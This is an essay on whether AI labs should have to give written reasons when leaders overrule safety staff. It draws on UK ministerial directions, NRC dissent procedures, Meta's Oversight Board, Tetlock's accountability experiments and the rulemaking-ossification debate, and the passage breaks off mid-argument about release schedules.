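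Some directions are too sensitive to publish immediately. If the public learned that officials considered a bailout poor value, for instance, the company's creditors might panic and cause it to collapse. A Treasury answer on the website Parallel Parliament explains that the permanent secretary sends such a direction confidentially to the chairs of two parliamentary committees, with the reasons for secrecy and an estimate of when it can end. An AI company could send a regulator the details of a weak safety filter on the same terms. But the public may not know that a secret direction exists. Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026) records that when an MP asked whether ministers had issued any since July 2024, the Treasury replied that it doesn't publish that information.

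### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an individual engineer can start the process. Staff who disagree with a draft can refuse to endorse it and put their reasons on file, which the agency calls non-concurrence. Once the agency has taken a position, an employee or contractor can file a *differing professional opinion*. The NRC (2023) directive describes these steps:

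1. The objector, who should normally have raised the matter with managers already, explains in writing what is wrong with the agency's position, what could happen if it stays the same, and what the alternatives are.
2. The agency appoints a review panel, normally of three people, including one from a list the objector supplies. Its chair can't be the objector's boss.
3. The panel interviews people, reads the records and writes a report, which doesn't bind anyone.
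4. A senior manager decides and gives the objector a written rationale.
5. If the objector asks, management considers publishing the file, with redactions if necessary.

The directive set a target of 135 business days for this, or about six months, and another 77 for an appeal.

*NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute about the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. One of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test in December 2016. The generators power safety equipment if the grid fails, and the plant's licence let the reactor run for only ten days with one out of service. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, and NRC staff agreed both times. Troy Pruett, who supervised the agency's inspectors at the plant, filed two objections.

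The panel found a great deal wrong with the approvals. The staff had ignored their own guidance not to consider requests for more than 14 days, and hadn't explained why. They hadn't independently checked the owner's risk calculations before the first approval. The owner had assumed that no other safety equipment would be out of service in the meantime. The NRC had also turned down a 65-day request from another plant, D.C. Cook, and the panel could find no difference between the two cases.

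Even so, a majority of the panel thought the approvals were right, and the approvals stood. Lochbaum, a longtime critic of the NRC who then worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the panel's conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence in its report. The panel's position is more reasonable than he suggests, because staff can justify a safe decision badly. But a court that found the same unexplained difference between two plants might well have sent the decision back.

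The panel also took until June 2017 to report, long after the 62 days were over.

Few staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) file differing professional opinions, and appeals almost never succeed. The NRC told Congress in 2025 that staff had filed 63 since 2008 and appealed in 25 cases, and that one appeal changed the outcome. The agency concluded that appeals weren't worth the effort and abolished them. The low success rate fits that conclusion, but it would also fit top managers simply backing their subordinates. The outcome data cover only appeals, so they don't show how often the first review changed something.

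Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the NRC has since cut the time allowed for the main process as well, to a target of 11 to 21 business days. Managers now rate each issue by its importance to safety, and reviewers work on nothing else until they finish. Two trials of a similar change to the non-concurrence process took an average of 7.5 business days. A company could probably fit a review of that length into a launch schedule, though a panel may not have time to find 18 problems.

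Results from staff surveys are mixed. In the NRC (2014) assessment, all nine objectors who replied said managers had heard their views, and seven said the process had improved the final decision. But 18% of staff across the agency worried that using the process could damage their careers, and another 46% weren't sure. Results were much worse in a survey of staff who had made formal objections, described in Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). In that survey, 63% felt excluded from work activities afterwards, and only 32% thought managers had fully considered their views. So few people file objections that a few replies can change these percentages a lot. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) points out that the "100%" of objectors who reported bad consequences in one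 later survey might have been a single person.

Harrison (2018) interviewed NRC managers for the agency's *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* and found broad agreement that they would keep the process even if it never changed a decision, because it gives staff a formal hearing and a reply. The record can also help outsiders. In September 2026 two senior members of Congress, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, asked the agency for every formal dissent about its current overhaul of nuclear regulation, together with management's responses (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They could ask for specific documents because the agency has to create them.

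### Meta and its Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up its Oversight Board to review decisions about what people can post. The board's members include academics, journalists and former politicians, and they have decided selected appeals since 2020. As Dawn explains, Meta must follow their rulings on whether to remove or restore a post, but it can reject their recommendations on its wider rules. Meta publishes a response to every recommendation.

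In 2023 the board considered a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence. Meta had left it up as newsworthy. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta took down the video, as it had to, but refused to suspend him. It said a suspension would go beyond its normal penalties and be inconsistent with its policies. Outsiders could compare this reason with Meta's published rules on public figures, but the board could not force a suspension.

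Meta accepts most of the Oversight Board's recommendations, at least in some form. The Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and says that 74% are complete, in progress or, according to Meta, work it already does. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* says that the company has committed to implementing, or exploring whether it can implement, 80% of 326 recommendations. These percentages make Meta look more responsive than it is, because it may explore a change without making it, and it deserves little credit for agreeing to what it already does.

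A later status report is less encouraging. The contents list of Meta's appendix for the second half of 2025 covers 89 recommendations, of which 21 were complete, 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term and two would get no further updates. The 24% completion rate covers only the recommendations Meta was still tracking, so the rate for all of them is probably higher. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Meta must prove that it has carried out a recommendation before the board counts it as implemented.

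Meta began labelling AI-generated content in 2024 after the Oversight Board recommended it. It also gave users more specific notices when it removed their posts at a government's request. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year. Meta might have made some of these changes anyway. It also controls how much effort it puts into reporting on them, and has moved from quarterly to twice-yearly updates, which Meta (2025) attributed partly to limited resources.

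Meta can also avoid the duty to explain by not asking the board for advice. In January 2025 it ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech without first consulting the board. The board later criticised Meta for acting hastily, but Meta had no rejection to explain because the board had not made a recommendation beforehand. OpenAI's chief executive similarly announced adult mode before consulting the company's wellbeing council.

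### Trigger, timing and consequence

| | What triggers the duty | When the decision-maker gives reasons | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Approval of a new drug | At approval; the public sees a summary within 48 hours and the rest within 30 days | The approval stands |
| Ministerial directions | A senior official's formal objection to spending | The minister signs before the official acts; publication usually follows | The minister becomes responsible |
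| NRC | An employee's or contractor's written objection | Until recently, often months after the decision; publication only if the objector asks and managers agree | The decision usually stands |
| Meta | A recommendation from the board | After the recommendation | Nothing, unless the board also made a binding ruling |

Ministerial directions seem the best model for an AI lab's most serious disputes. The minister has to sign before the money goes out, the exchange can be over in a day, and objecting protects the official who does it. At the NRC, by contrast, many staff believe that objecting puts their careers at risk. A lab could require its head of safety to ask for a signed order before carrying out a release they consider unsafe.

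That would work less well without a parliament. A permanent secretary asks for a direction partly because a parliamentary committee will otherwise blame them. A lab's head of safety answers only to the company, which can dismiss anyone who asks too often. A law could create the same motive by making the head of safety personally answerable to a regulator for each release unless the chief executive had taken responsibility for it in writing.

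The FDA's rule is better at revealing disagreements that no senior person takes up. A tester's remark that a model's behaviour was "slightly off" would never lead to a formal order, but it might remain in a review that managers weren't allowed to alter. The two rules could be combined, with published reviews for every major release and a signed order when the head of safety objects.

Both rules seem practical. The FDA published packages for 174 new drugs in five years, including many that recorded disputes, while protecting trade secrets. Britain has had ministerial directions for decades without paralysing its government. Insurers, members of parliament, journalists and patients have used the resulting records, sometimes years later.

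### The overrides that never happened

It is much harder to tell whether these duties prevent bad decisions. A minister who drops a wasteful project to avoid a direction leaves nothing to publish. Durrant says in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* that ministers normally choose another option when officials warn them about a policy's value or feasibility. If so, most of the benefit never appears in the published record. But ministers also listen to warnings because the warnings are good, and might do so without any threat of publication.

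The number of published overrides doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose permanent secretaries threaten to ask for a direction 50 times a year and ministers back down 45 times, so the public sees five directions. If the public sees only two the next year, ministers may have become more careful and backed down 48 times out of 50. Or permanent secretaries may have become more reluctant to object and threatened only 20 times, with ministers backing down 18 times. Harrison found that NRC managers had reached the same conclusion about their own process, since filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

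Britain's switch to routine publication in 2011 allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Figures from the Institute for Government imply about 50 ministerial directions between 1990 and the May 2010 election, or roughly two and a half a year. There were only five from then until early 2015, about one a year. Publication may have made ministers more cautious, but a coalition government that was cutting spending had also just taken office, and the number of directions later rose well above its old level.

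A lab could collect better evidence by recording each planned release when safety staff first object to it, before anyone knows whether leadership will overrule them. An auditor could later count how many plans leadership changed, dropped or pushed through, and compare the counts from before and after the lab began publishing its reasons.

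## Does having to give reasons improve judgment?

Until a lab keeps records like these, the best evidence on whether a duty to publish reasons would improve decisions comes from psychology experiments. Supporters expect that people who know they must justify a decision will imagine what a critic would say, and so find the weak points while they can still change their minds. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied accountability since the early 1980s, calls this "preemptive self-criticism". He has shown that it happens, but only in fairly specific circumstances. Accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good", he told Beck (2017).

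### Thinking first or committing first

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) asked 325 University of California students about four policies: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. One group answered anonymously. The others expected to defend their opinions to another student in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about that student's politics, while others expected a consistent liberal or conservative.

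The experimenters also varied the order of events. Some students wrote down their thoughts on each policy before marking how far they supported it, and the rest marked their position first. Coders then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. A student who saw only one side scored 1, a student who saw two sides without connecting them scored 3, and a student who weighed the sides against each other scored 5. The averages were:

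| Who the student expected to face | Wrote thoughts, then took a position | Took a position, then wrote thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Students who expected to face a stranger thought in more complex ways than anonymous students when they wrote before taking a position. When they took a position first, they thought in simpler ways than anonymous students and mostly collected reasons why they were right. The published test statistics imply gaps of roughly 0.9 and 0.8 standard deviations, both large for this kind of experiment.

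All the students knew before they took a position whether they would have to explain it, so advance warning alone wasn't enough. They also had to think before they committed. A law would give every chief executive advance warning, but one who decided to launch and then wrote the memo would be in the same position as the students who thought least.

Students who knew their partner's politics moved towards their partner's position. On a seven-point scale where higher scores were more liberal, anonymous students averaged 4.80, students expecting a liberal partner 5.49, and students expecting a conservative one 4.37. The students shifted only when they had written down their thoughts first. This suggests that they were trying to see the issue from the other person's point of view, rather than pandering automatically, as Tetlock and his co-authors had thought they might be.

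Complex thinking isn't necessarily accurate, and nobody can mark an opinion on the death penalty right or wrong. Even the most thoughtful group averaged only 2.05 for complexity. But in earlier experiments on judging other people, Tetlock had found that accountable subjects relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident. Stressing the importance of a task made overconfidence worse, so high stakes alone may not make an executive careful about a release.

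An older experiment by Fox and Staw (1979) looks more like the position of a chief executive under pressure. Subjects managing a failing policy were most likely to put more resources into it when their jobs were insecure and their board was sceptical.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research up to that point. They concluded that only a few special kinds of accountability make people think harder, and that thinking harder sometimes makes a decision worse. The law professor Seidenfeld (2001), in *The Psychology of Accountability and Political Review of Agency Rules*, draws four conditions from their review. Accountability is most likely to help when the decision-maker:

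1. knows about it before deciding;
2. thinks the audience has a legitimate reason to ask;
3. expects the audience to judge the reasoning more than the result;
4. doesn't know which result the audience wants.

Adelberg and Batson (1978), whom Seidenfeld cites, showed that a known audience can badly distort a choice. They asked people to divide financial aid among students who would have to drop out if they got too little, and there wasn't enough for everyone. People who had to answer to the applicants tended to give all of them too little, which was easier to explain than refusing some but wasted the money.

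### Answering for the reasoning or the result

Several experiments support judging people on how they decided. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) had people estimate the attitudes of strangers. Those who had to answer for their method gave better-calibrated probabilities, so things they called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. Those who had to answer for their results showed no such benefit. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that business students were less likely to keep funding a losing investment if they expected to be evaluated on their strategy rather than its outcome.

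A much larger test points the other way. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 people forecast world events in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. They answered up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers scored some forecasters on accuracy, some on the quality of their reasoning, and some on an equal mix of the two. To score reasoning, they used other forecasters' ratings of the written explanations and gave credit for good habits such as updating forecasts often.

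The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a forecast, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. The averaged forecasts scored 0.28 for people held accountable for accuracy, 0.30 for the mixed group, and 0.33 for people held accountable for their reasoning. A comparison group with no accountability scored 0.41, although the researchers had not assigned people to it at random. On a yes-or-no question, someone would score about 0.28 by always giving the right answer a 63% chance, about 0.33 by giving it 59%, and about 0.41 by giving it 55%.

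Having to explain their reasoning probably helped forecasters, but less than being judged on accuracy did. The gap between the two groups grew over the ten months, probably because people judged on accuracy were freer to experiment and learn from their mistakes. The gap was much smaller among individual forecasters than in the group averages, and on one of the two measures of accuracy it disappeared.

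The people who were held accountable for their reasoning wrote more persuasive explanations than those held accountable for accuracy. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing an explanation from the first group, compared with 8.2% for the second. But the changes improved readers' accuracy by about the same amount either way. A duty to publish reasons might likewise teach executives to write convincing memos faster than it teaches them to make good decisions.

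AI labs can't directly copy the accuracy group. The forecasters learned from more than a hundred questions with clear answers, whereas a lab makes a few major releases a year, and the disasters its safety staff fear most are rare. A reckless release that happens to go well looks like a sound one. But the company could check some of the claims in a memo within weeks, such as how quickly monitoring will catch misuse, and track how accurate its claims are from one release to the next.

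Scoring results might also help the objectors. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) advise intelligence agencies on the same choice. Managers can dismiss an unpopular analyst's work as badly reasoned, they write, but a formal record of who was right can eventually vindicate the analyst. A safety tester who kept objecting to harmless releases would lose credibility under the same record, which seems fair.

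### Judges who write first

Judges decide cases for a living, so they make better stand-ins for executives than students do. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias*, ran three experiments on serving judges in China. In the first, judges received a case and material meant to make them dislike the defendant. The material affected judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding significantly less than those who went straight to a decision.

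In the second experiment, Liu made judges deliberate for a set period, and this reduced the bias similarly. The benefit of writing reasons may therefore come largely from slowing down. If so, a lab could get much of that benefit by requiring two days between the safety group's advice and the chief executive's decision, without publishing anything. However, outsiders would have nothing to check, and a busy executive could easily spend the two days on other work instead of deliberating.

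Liu's third experiment is the most worrying for a rule that would make AI labs publish their reasons. When judges delegated the writing, as American judges often do to their clerks, their biases became stronger. A chief executive who made a decision and then asked the legal department for a memo would be doing the same thing. A regulator couldn't check who wrote the memo, but it could require the chief executive to answer questions about it in person. An executive who expected to be questioned would have a reason to think through the memo's reasoning.

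Written reasons can also hide the real ones, as they did in the census case. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that Chinese judges swayed by something they should have ignored could use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. Judges can also leave out their real reasons more innocently. Chinese judges may not cite earlier cases as the basis for a judgment, and in surveys most have said that such cases hardly matter to them. But in an experiment by Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021), they spent more time on earlier cases than on statutes and followed them to a significant degree, though they rarely mentioned them.

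Having to give reasons can also change which considerations count. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, studied the choice between following a legal rule and doing what seems fair. Judges who had to justify themselves in writing kept closer to the formal rule, according to Bar-Ilan University's *judicial decision making*. This could help a lab that has a written limit, such as a rule that a filter may let through at most 1% of attacks, because executives would probably be more reluctant to exceed it. But no written rule covers a tester's feeling that a model is "slightly off", so having to give reasons could lead executives to give such feelings even less weight than they do now.

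### Jam and devil's advocates

People can make good judgments that they can't explain. Wilson and Schooler (1991) gave 49 students five strawberry jams that experts at *Consumer Reports* had already ranked. Students who just tasted and rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The average correlation was only 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler argued that people focus on features that are easy to describe, such as chunkiness, and then adjust their preferences to fit.

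In a second study, students who analysed their reasons chose university courses that matched expert opinion less well.

Executives should still have to explain themselves when they overrule a safety group. They are answering a specific recommendation, often with test results attached, which is different from explaining a taste, as people did in the jam study. That study is more relevant to the testers. If a company made them justify every worry, some might talk themselves out of a sound instinct because they couldn't put it into words. It would be safer to let testers object without giving full reasons, and to require those only from the person who overrules them.

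A company might also seek the benefits of criticism by appointing someone to argue against each launch. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this idea in 2001 by comparing groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas. People who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more support for what they already believed, perhaps because nobody has to take an assigned opinion seriously.

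A chief executive who overrules a safety objection has already heard it from people who believe it, and doesn't need to imagine it. A duty to publish reasons would therefore improve the decision less than it would for someone deciding alone, though it would still stop the executive from ignoring the objection. But this research also suggests that real dissent is so valuable that the duty might do more harm than good if it made safety staff more guarded.

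### Why courts may suit agencies

In *Cognitive Loafing, Social Conformity, and Judicial Review of Agency Rulemaking*, Seidenfeld (2002) uses the psychology to defend hard-look review. He concludes that such review makes agency staff more careful, reduces their biases and counters some of the problems of group decisions. Courts meet the four conditions reasonably well. Staff who draft an important rule know from the start that somebody may sue, and they generally accept that judges are entitled to review their work. The judges review the agency's reasoning, as in *State Farm*, and the staff can't know which judges will hear the case.

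Seidenfeld contrasts this with oversight by politicians. Agencies send the cost-benefit analysis of a major rule to the White House budget office, whose reviewers have a reputation for worrying about costs. Staff can guess what these reviewers want, so they lean towards cheaper rules. Congressional committees care mostly about the result, so staff either give influential members what they want or stubbornly defend what they have already proposed.

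His argument applies findings from experiments on individuals, most of them not officials, to large organisations. He also accepts that reviewers are kinder to the reasoning when they like the result. Wagner (2025), in *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy*, is much less optimistic about the courts. She argues that the groups taking part in rulemaking are badly unbalanced, that judicial review worsens the imbalance, and that it encourages agencies to negotiate the science with industry. If industry is usually the side that sues, staff can work out which conclusion is safer without knowing who the judge will be.

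A duty on AI labs to give reasons could be lopsided too. If it applied only to overrides, a chief executive who took the safety group's advice would not have to explain that decision, however weak the advice was. That would push decisions towards delay without necessarily improving them. Some supporters would welcome the delay, but it is a different benefit from better judgment. A company could reduce the bias by also recording its reasons for accepting objections.

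The experiments also bear on the *Chenery* rule against after-the-fact reasons. *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (2025) proposes letting agencies add reasons later, arguing that they write impenetrable explanations when they must justify a rule completely on the day they adopt it. But an agency that could supply its reasons later would have less cause to look for problems beforehand, and judging by the students who wrote last, it would mostly find support for what it had already done.

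### An executive with a launch date

Lab leaders meet the four conditions much less well than agencies do. They would know about the duty to give reasons, but they often commit early. By the time the safety group reports, the chief executive may have given investors, customers or the public a date, or at least promised the product, as Altman did with adult mode. Reasons written at that stage will probably be defensive.

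Executives also know that their readers include investors, regulators, journalists and their own staff. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which employees of several advertising agencies discussed an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. A chief executive writing for the public would similarly emphasise the safeguards and say little about the share price.

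Some executives might not accept that their readers have a right to an explanation. People who think a reviewer is trying to change their beliefs tend to defend themselves harder, and a chief executive could easily see a safety campaign group that way. Seidenfeld suggests that agency staff in the Reagan years may have reacted like this to White House reviewers they suspected of wanting to stop all regulation, though he found no clear evidence that the staff rigged their analyses. A lab would probably give a more honest account to a panel of respected engineers than to a campaign group or a politician.

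Outside readers would also tend to judge a decision by its result. If a release caused harm, journalists would compare the memo with the damage, as members of parliament did with the Kids Company letters. If nothing went wrong, hardly anyone would read it. An executive who foresaw this might put more effort into avoiding blame than into getting the decision right, for example by refusing a sensible release that carried a small risk of an embarrassing accident. Tetlock and Mellers list excessive risk aversion among the known side effects of accountability.

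The students also lost nothing by changing their minds, whereas a six-week delay could cost a lab a great deal of revenue. Tetlock and Mellers recall that managers at the food company Heinz once received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying early for services, at a cost to the company. An executive whose wealth depended on a launch could similarly postpone a test that might produce unwelcome results until the week after signing the memo.

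AI releases are also hard to predict and increasingly political. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that accountability generally didn't improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

### When to write, and for whom

The students in these experiments gave opinions on public policy, and the Chinese judges decided invented cases from a file. None of the experiments involved a chief executive with money at stake facing technical staff who wanted a delay. Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. People often recommend accountability as a cure for discrimination at work, but *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) was the first workplace field experiment on it.

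The effects probably won't be the same size among real executives, who have stronger motives than students to defend a bad decision but also more to fear from looking foolish than a student facing a taped chat. The harm from writing reasons too late seems most likely to hold, because a company that has promised a launch date is far more committed than a student who has ticked a box. Studies of both students and judges support the benefit of writing reasons early, though Liu's second experiment doesn't show how much of that benefit comes from the pause.

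The evidence favours having the chief executive write the reasons personally, before the company announces a launch date. The first readers should be specialists whose views the executive can't predict. A regulator could pick three at random from a larger pool after the executive has signed, and ask them to assess the reasoning before anyone knows how the launch went. The experiments give much less support to publication itself, because an executive can often guess how the public will react. Publication therefore has to be justified mainly by its other benefits.

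Labs will often want to announce a release date before testing ends, because customers and business partners need to plan. They could then write part of the memo when they set the date, recording which test results would make them wait. In the hypothetical release where the filter let through 4% of attacks, the chief executive would then have had to decide, before anyone knew that figure, what failure rate would justify a three-week delay.

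## Does strict review of reasons slow decisions down?

Writing a memo early and showing it to three specialists takes time, and a company with a launch date will resent the delay. American agencies have complained about a worse version of this problem for decades. Lawyers call it *ossification*, meaning that agencies slow down or abandon decisions because the procedure for justifying them has become too burdensome.

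McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) makes the classic argument that strict review slows decisions down. In 1946, Congress designed a simple procedure in which an agency published a proposal, read the public's comments, and issued the rule with a short statement of its purpose. Courts, presidents and Congress then added so many requirements that making a rule was hardly easier than deciding cases one at a time. Agencies began looking for ways around the procedure, which usually gave the public less say.

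Hard-look review adds to the burden because a court can throw out a whole rule if the agency leaves one important comment unanswered, and the agency can't tell in advance which comments a judge will think important. Companies that oppose the rule hire consultants to attack every detail. The agency answers everything, and its staff spend years defending one rule when they could have written several. McGarity (2013), in *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity*, told a Senate subcommittee that agencies also leave outdated rules alone because revising them would mean repeating the process. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, set limits on asbestos, benzene and cotton dust in its early years, but its output later fell sharply. In August 2013 it proposed a limit on silica dust that it expected to save nearly 700 lives a year, and it issued the final rule in March 2016.

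### The car agency that turned to recalls

The best-known evidence concerns the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the agency that lost the airbag case. Congress began federal car-safety regulation in 1966, partly to make manufacturers develop safety equipment they wouldn't otherwise have developed. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Mashaw and Harfst restate the findings of their 1990 book about what happened next. Between 1968 and 1978, the agency lost six of its ten court cases over rules. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practical, which the agency could hardly supply for equipment that few cars had yet. In 1972 a court sent back its passive-restraint rule because the agency hadn't specified the crash-test dummies precisely enough.

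Judges were much more lenient about recalls. The agency had to show only that a safety-related part had failed more than a trivial number of times, even if no failure had caused an accident. Manufacturers recalled about 15 million vehicles from 1966 to 1970 and over 39 million from 1976 to 1980. Mashaw and Harfst concluded that the agency had largely turned from making rules to recalls, which promised far less safety. A 2008 study they cite attributed only 2.4% of accidents to the vehicle's condition.

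Coglianese (2013), in *Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, told the same Senate subcommittee that the dates don't fit. After losing three cases in 1972, the agency issued an average of 56 rules a year for the next four years, slightly more than before. Its new proposals fell steeply only after October 1974, when Congress overrode a rule that kept cars from starting until the driver buckled up. The agency's budget had also been shrinking since 1972, and new agencies naturally write many of their rules early. The recall totals included recalls that manufacturers started, and the defect recalls that the agency initiated fell just after the 1972 defeats. The agency also reissued the passive-restraint rule, with better crash-test dummies, in about nine months.

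Coglianese's figures rule out sudden paralysis, but they don't show that court review did no harm, because a count of rules gives a small change to a mirror standard the same weight as a requirement for airbags. Mashaw and Harfst also connect the agency's defeat in court with the backlash in Congress. The 1972 ruling, which rested on an objection about crash-test dummies, blocked airbags and automatic belts but left the starter lock in place, so manufacturers fitted the lock to their 1974 models. Drivers hated it, which helped turn the public against the agency, and Congress banned it.

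The agency returned to making rules around 2000, but it mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already installing or planned to install, so they had little reason to sue. Coglianese estimates that only about 2% of the agency's rules reach a court decision, and that the agency wins completely in 61% of those cases. These numbers could mean that court review does little harm, or that the agency has learned to write rules that nobody objects to.

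### Counting the rules

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, looked for ossification in 41 years of records from the Department of the Interior, which manages national parks, protects endangered species and regulates mining on public land. They found 2,792 proposals that the department had opened to public comment between 1950 and 1990, and 2,718 final rules. They then compared the years before and after the mid-1970s, when rulemaking had supposedly ossified. The department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period, and nearly all its proposals still became rules, but they took much longer:

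| | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Rules finished within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Rules finished within a year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

Agencies used some of the extra time to explain their rules better. In a 1959 rule about two parks in Utah, the Park Service said only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words summarising and answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House. Yackee and Yackee think the delays were tolerable, since only 17 rules took five years or more.

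Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that they had started timing the rules too late. Courts expect a proposal to be close to the final rule, so agencies do most of the work before they publish anything. He cites a study of 90 air-pollution rules by Wendy Wagner and two colleagues, in which the Environmental Protection Agency took an average of about four years to reach a proposal and another year and a half to finish. Timing those rules from the proposal would have missed almost three-quarters of the total.

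Pierce also argues that ossification affects only controversial rules with high stakes, of which the whole government issues about 100 a year. Delays to so few rules may barely change an average that includes thousands of routine ones. Suppose an agency issues 97 routine rules that take six months each and three major ones that take three years each. If the major rules start taking six years each, the average rises only from 6.9 months to 8.0. However, Pierce admits that nobody has measured a large sample of major rules, so his narrower claim is based mostly on case studies.

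Broad studies of federal rulemaking have mostly found little sign that review slows rules down. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, studied all active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that extra procedures, such as White House review, might even speed rules up, though this effect could fade or reverse as a proposal aged. Perhaps agencies push hardest on the rules they know others will examine. O'Connell (2007) compiled data on federal rulemaking from 1983 to 2003, and Coglianese quotes her conclusion that the government was "not significantly ossified". The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes an earlier study of 150 environmental rules, which found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

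None of these studies can include a count of the rules that an agency never proposed because it expected to lose in court. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge this, and it is the main reason the two camps still disagree. Case studies can identify officials who gave up on an idea without showing how common they are. Counts of finished rules show that the government kept regulating, but not what it stopped trying to do.

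*Ossification Revisited* (Jordan, 2000) traced the rules that the federal appeals court in Washington sent back to agencies, or remanded, between 1985 and 1995. According to Yackee and Yackee's summary, agencies recovered at least part of their policy in all but five of 61 cases. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott reported in 1990 that challengers eventually won major changes in about 40% of remanded cases. The two results are compatible, because Schuck and Elliott looked mostly at decisions about particular people and companies, and because an agency can change a rule a great deal while keeping its main aim. Remands seem to delay policies more often than they end them.

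The delay may come less from giving reasons than from letting opponents use any gap in them to undo a decision. Pierce describes a board that Congress created in 1852 to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. The board had to state reasons for everything it did, but no court could review its actions, and within five years it had taken the steps needed to reduce explosions. One nineteenth-century board proves little about AI companies, but it suggests that a lab could publish its reasons quickly if nobody could use them to halt the release, and that most of the risk of ossification would come from a power to send decisions back for reconsideration.

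### Thousands of pages about a railway

Environmental impact statements show how much a duty to explain can grow. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, a federal agency must study and describe the environmental effects of a major project before approving it. The agency doesn't have to choose the cleanest option, much as an AI lab with a duty to give reasons could still overrule a safety objection.

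The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years. Final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, although under the council's own long-standing rules they should normally have been shorter than 150. Not all of that time was spent writing, since projects also wait for money, permits and design changes. Fewer than 1% of the decisions covered by the National Environmental Policy Act need a full statement. But agencies have good reason to write long ones, because a judge may ask about anything they left out.

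*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) involved a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal railway regulator wrote an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in 2021. An appeals court set the approval aside, largely because the regulator hadn't adequately studied the drilling and refining that the railway might encourage elsewhere. More than three years after the approval, the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court without dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five justices that courts should give agencies "substantial deference" on what to study and in how much detail, and that a flaw in a statement doesn't automatically justify blocking the project. Three others agreed with the result on narrower grounds.

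Telling judges to defer to agencies may change less than the justices hope. *Deference Realities* (2026), which used language models to classify court decisions, found no consistent link between the deference doctrine in force and how often agencies won. Agencies may take more legal risks when they expect judges to be lenient, which would keep their success rate about the same.

Congress tried a blunter remedy in 2023, when it limited most impact statements to 150 pages and generally gave agencies two years to finish them. Agencies can still add appendices of any length. A law on AI releases could limit statements of reasons to five pages from the start and confine reviewers to the objections staff had raised. The railway board lost in the appeals court over effects far from the line, and a lab would face the same problem if critics could fault it for any harm it hadn't discussed.

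### Two weeks in a release schedule

OpenAI's plans for autumn 2026 give a rough idea of what a delay would mean for a lab. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and intended to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, before it scrapped that model. The planned gap was therefore between 28 and 58 days, or about six weeks. Suppose a company on that schedule needs two weeks to justify an override:

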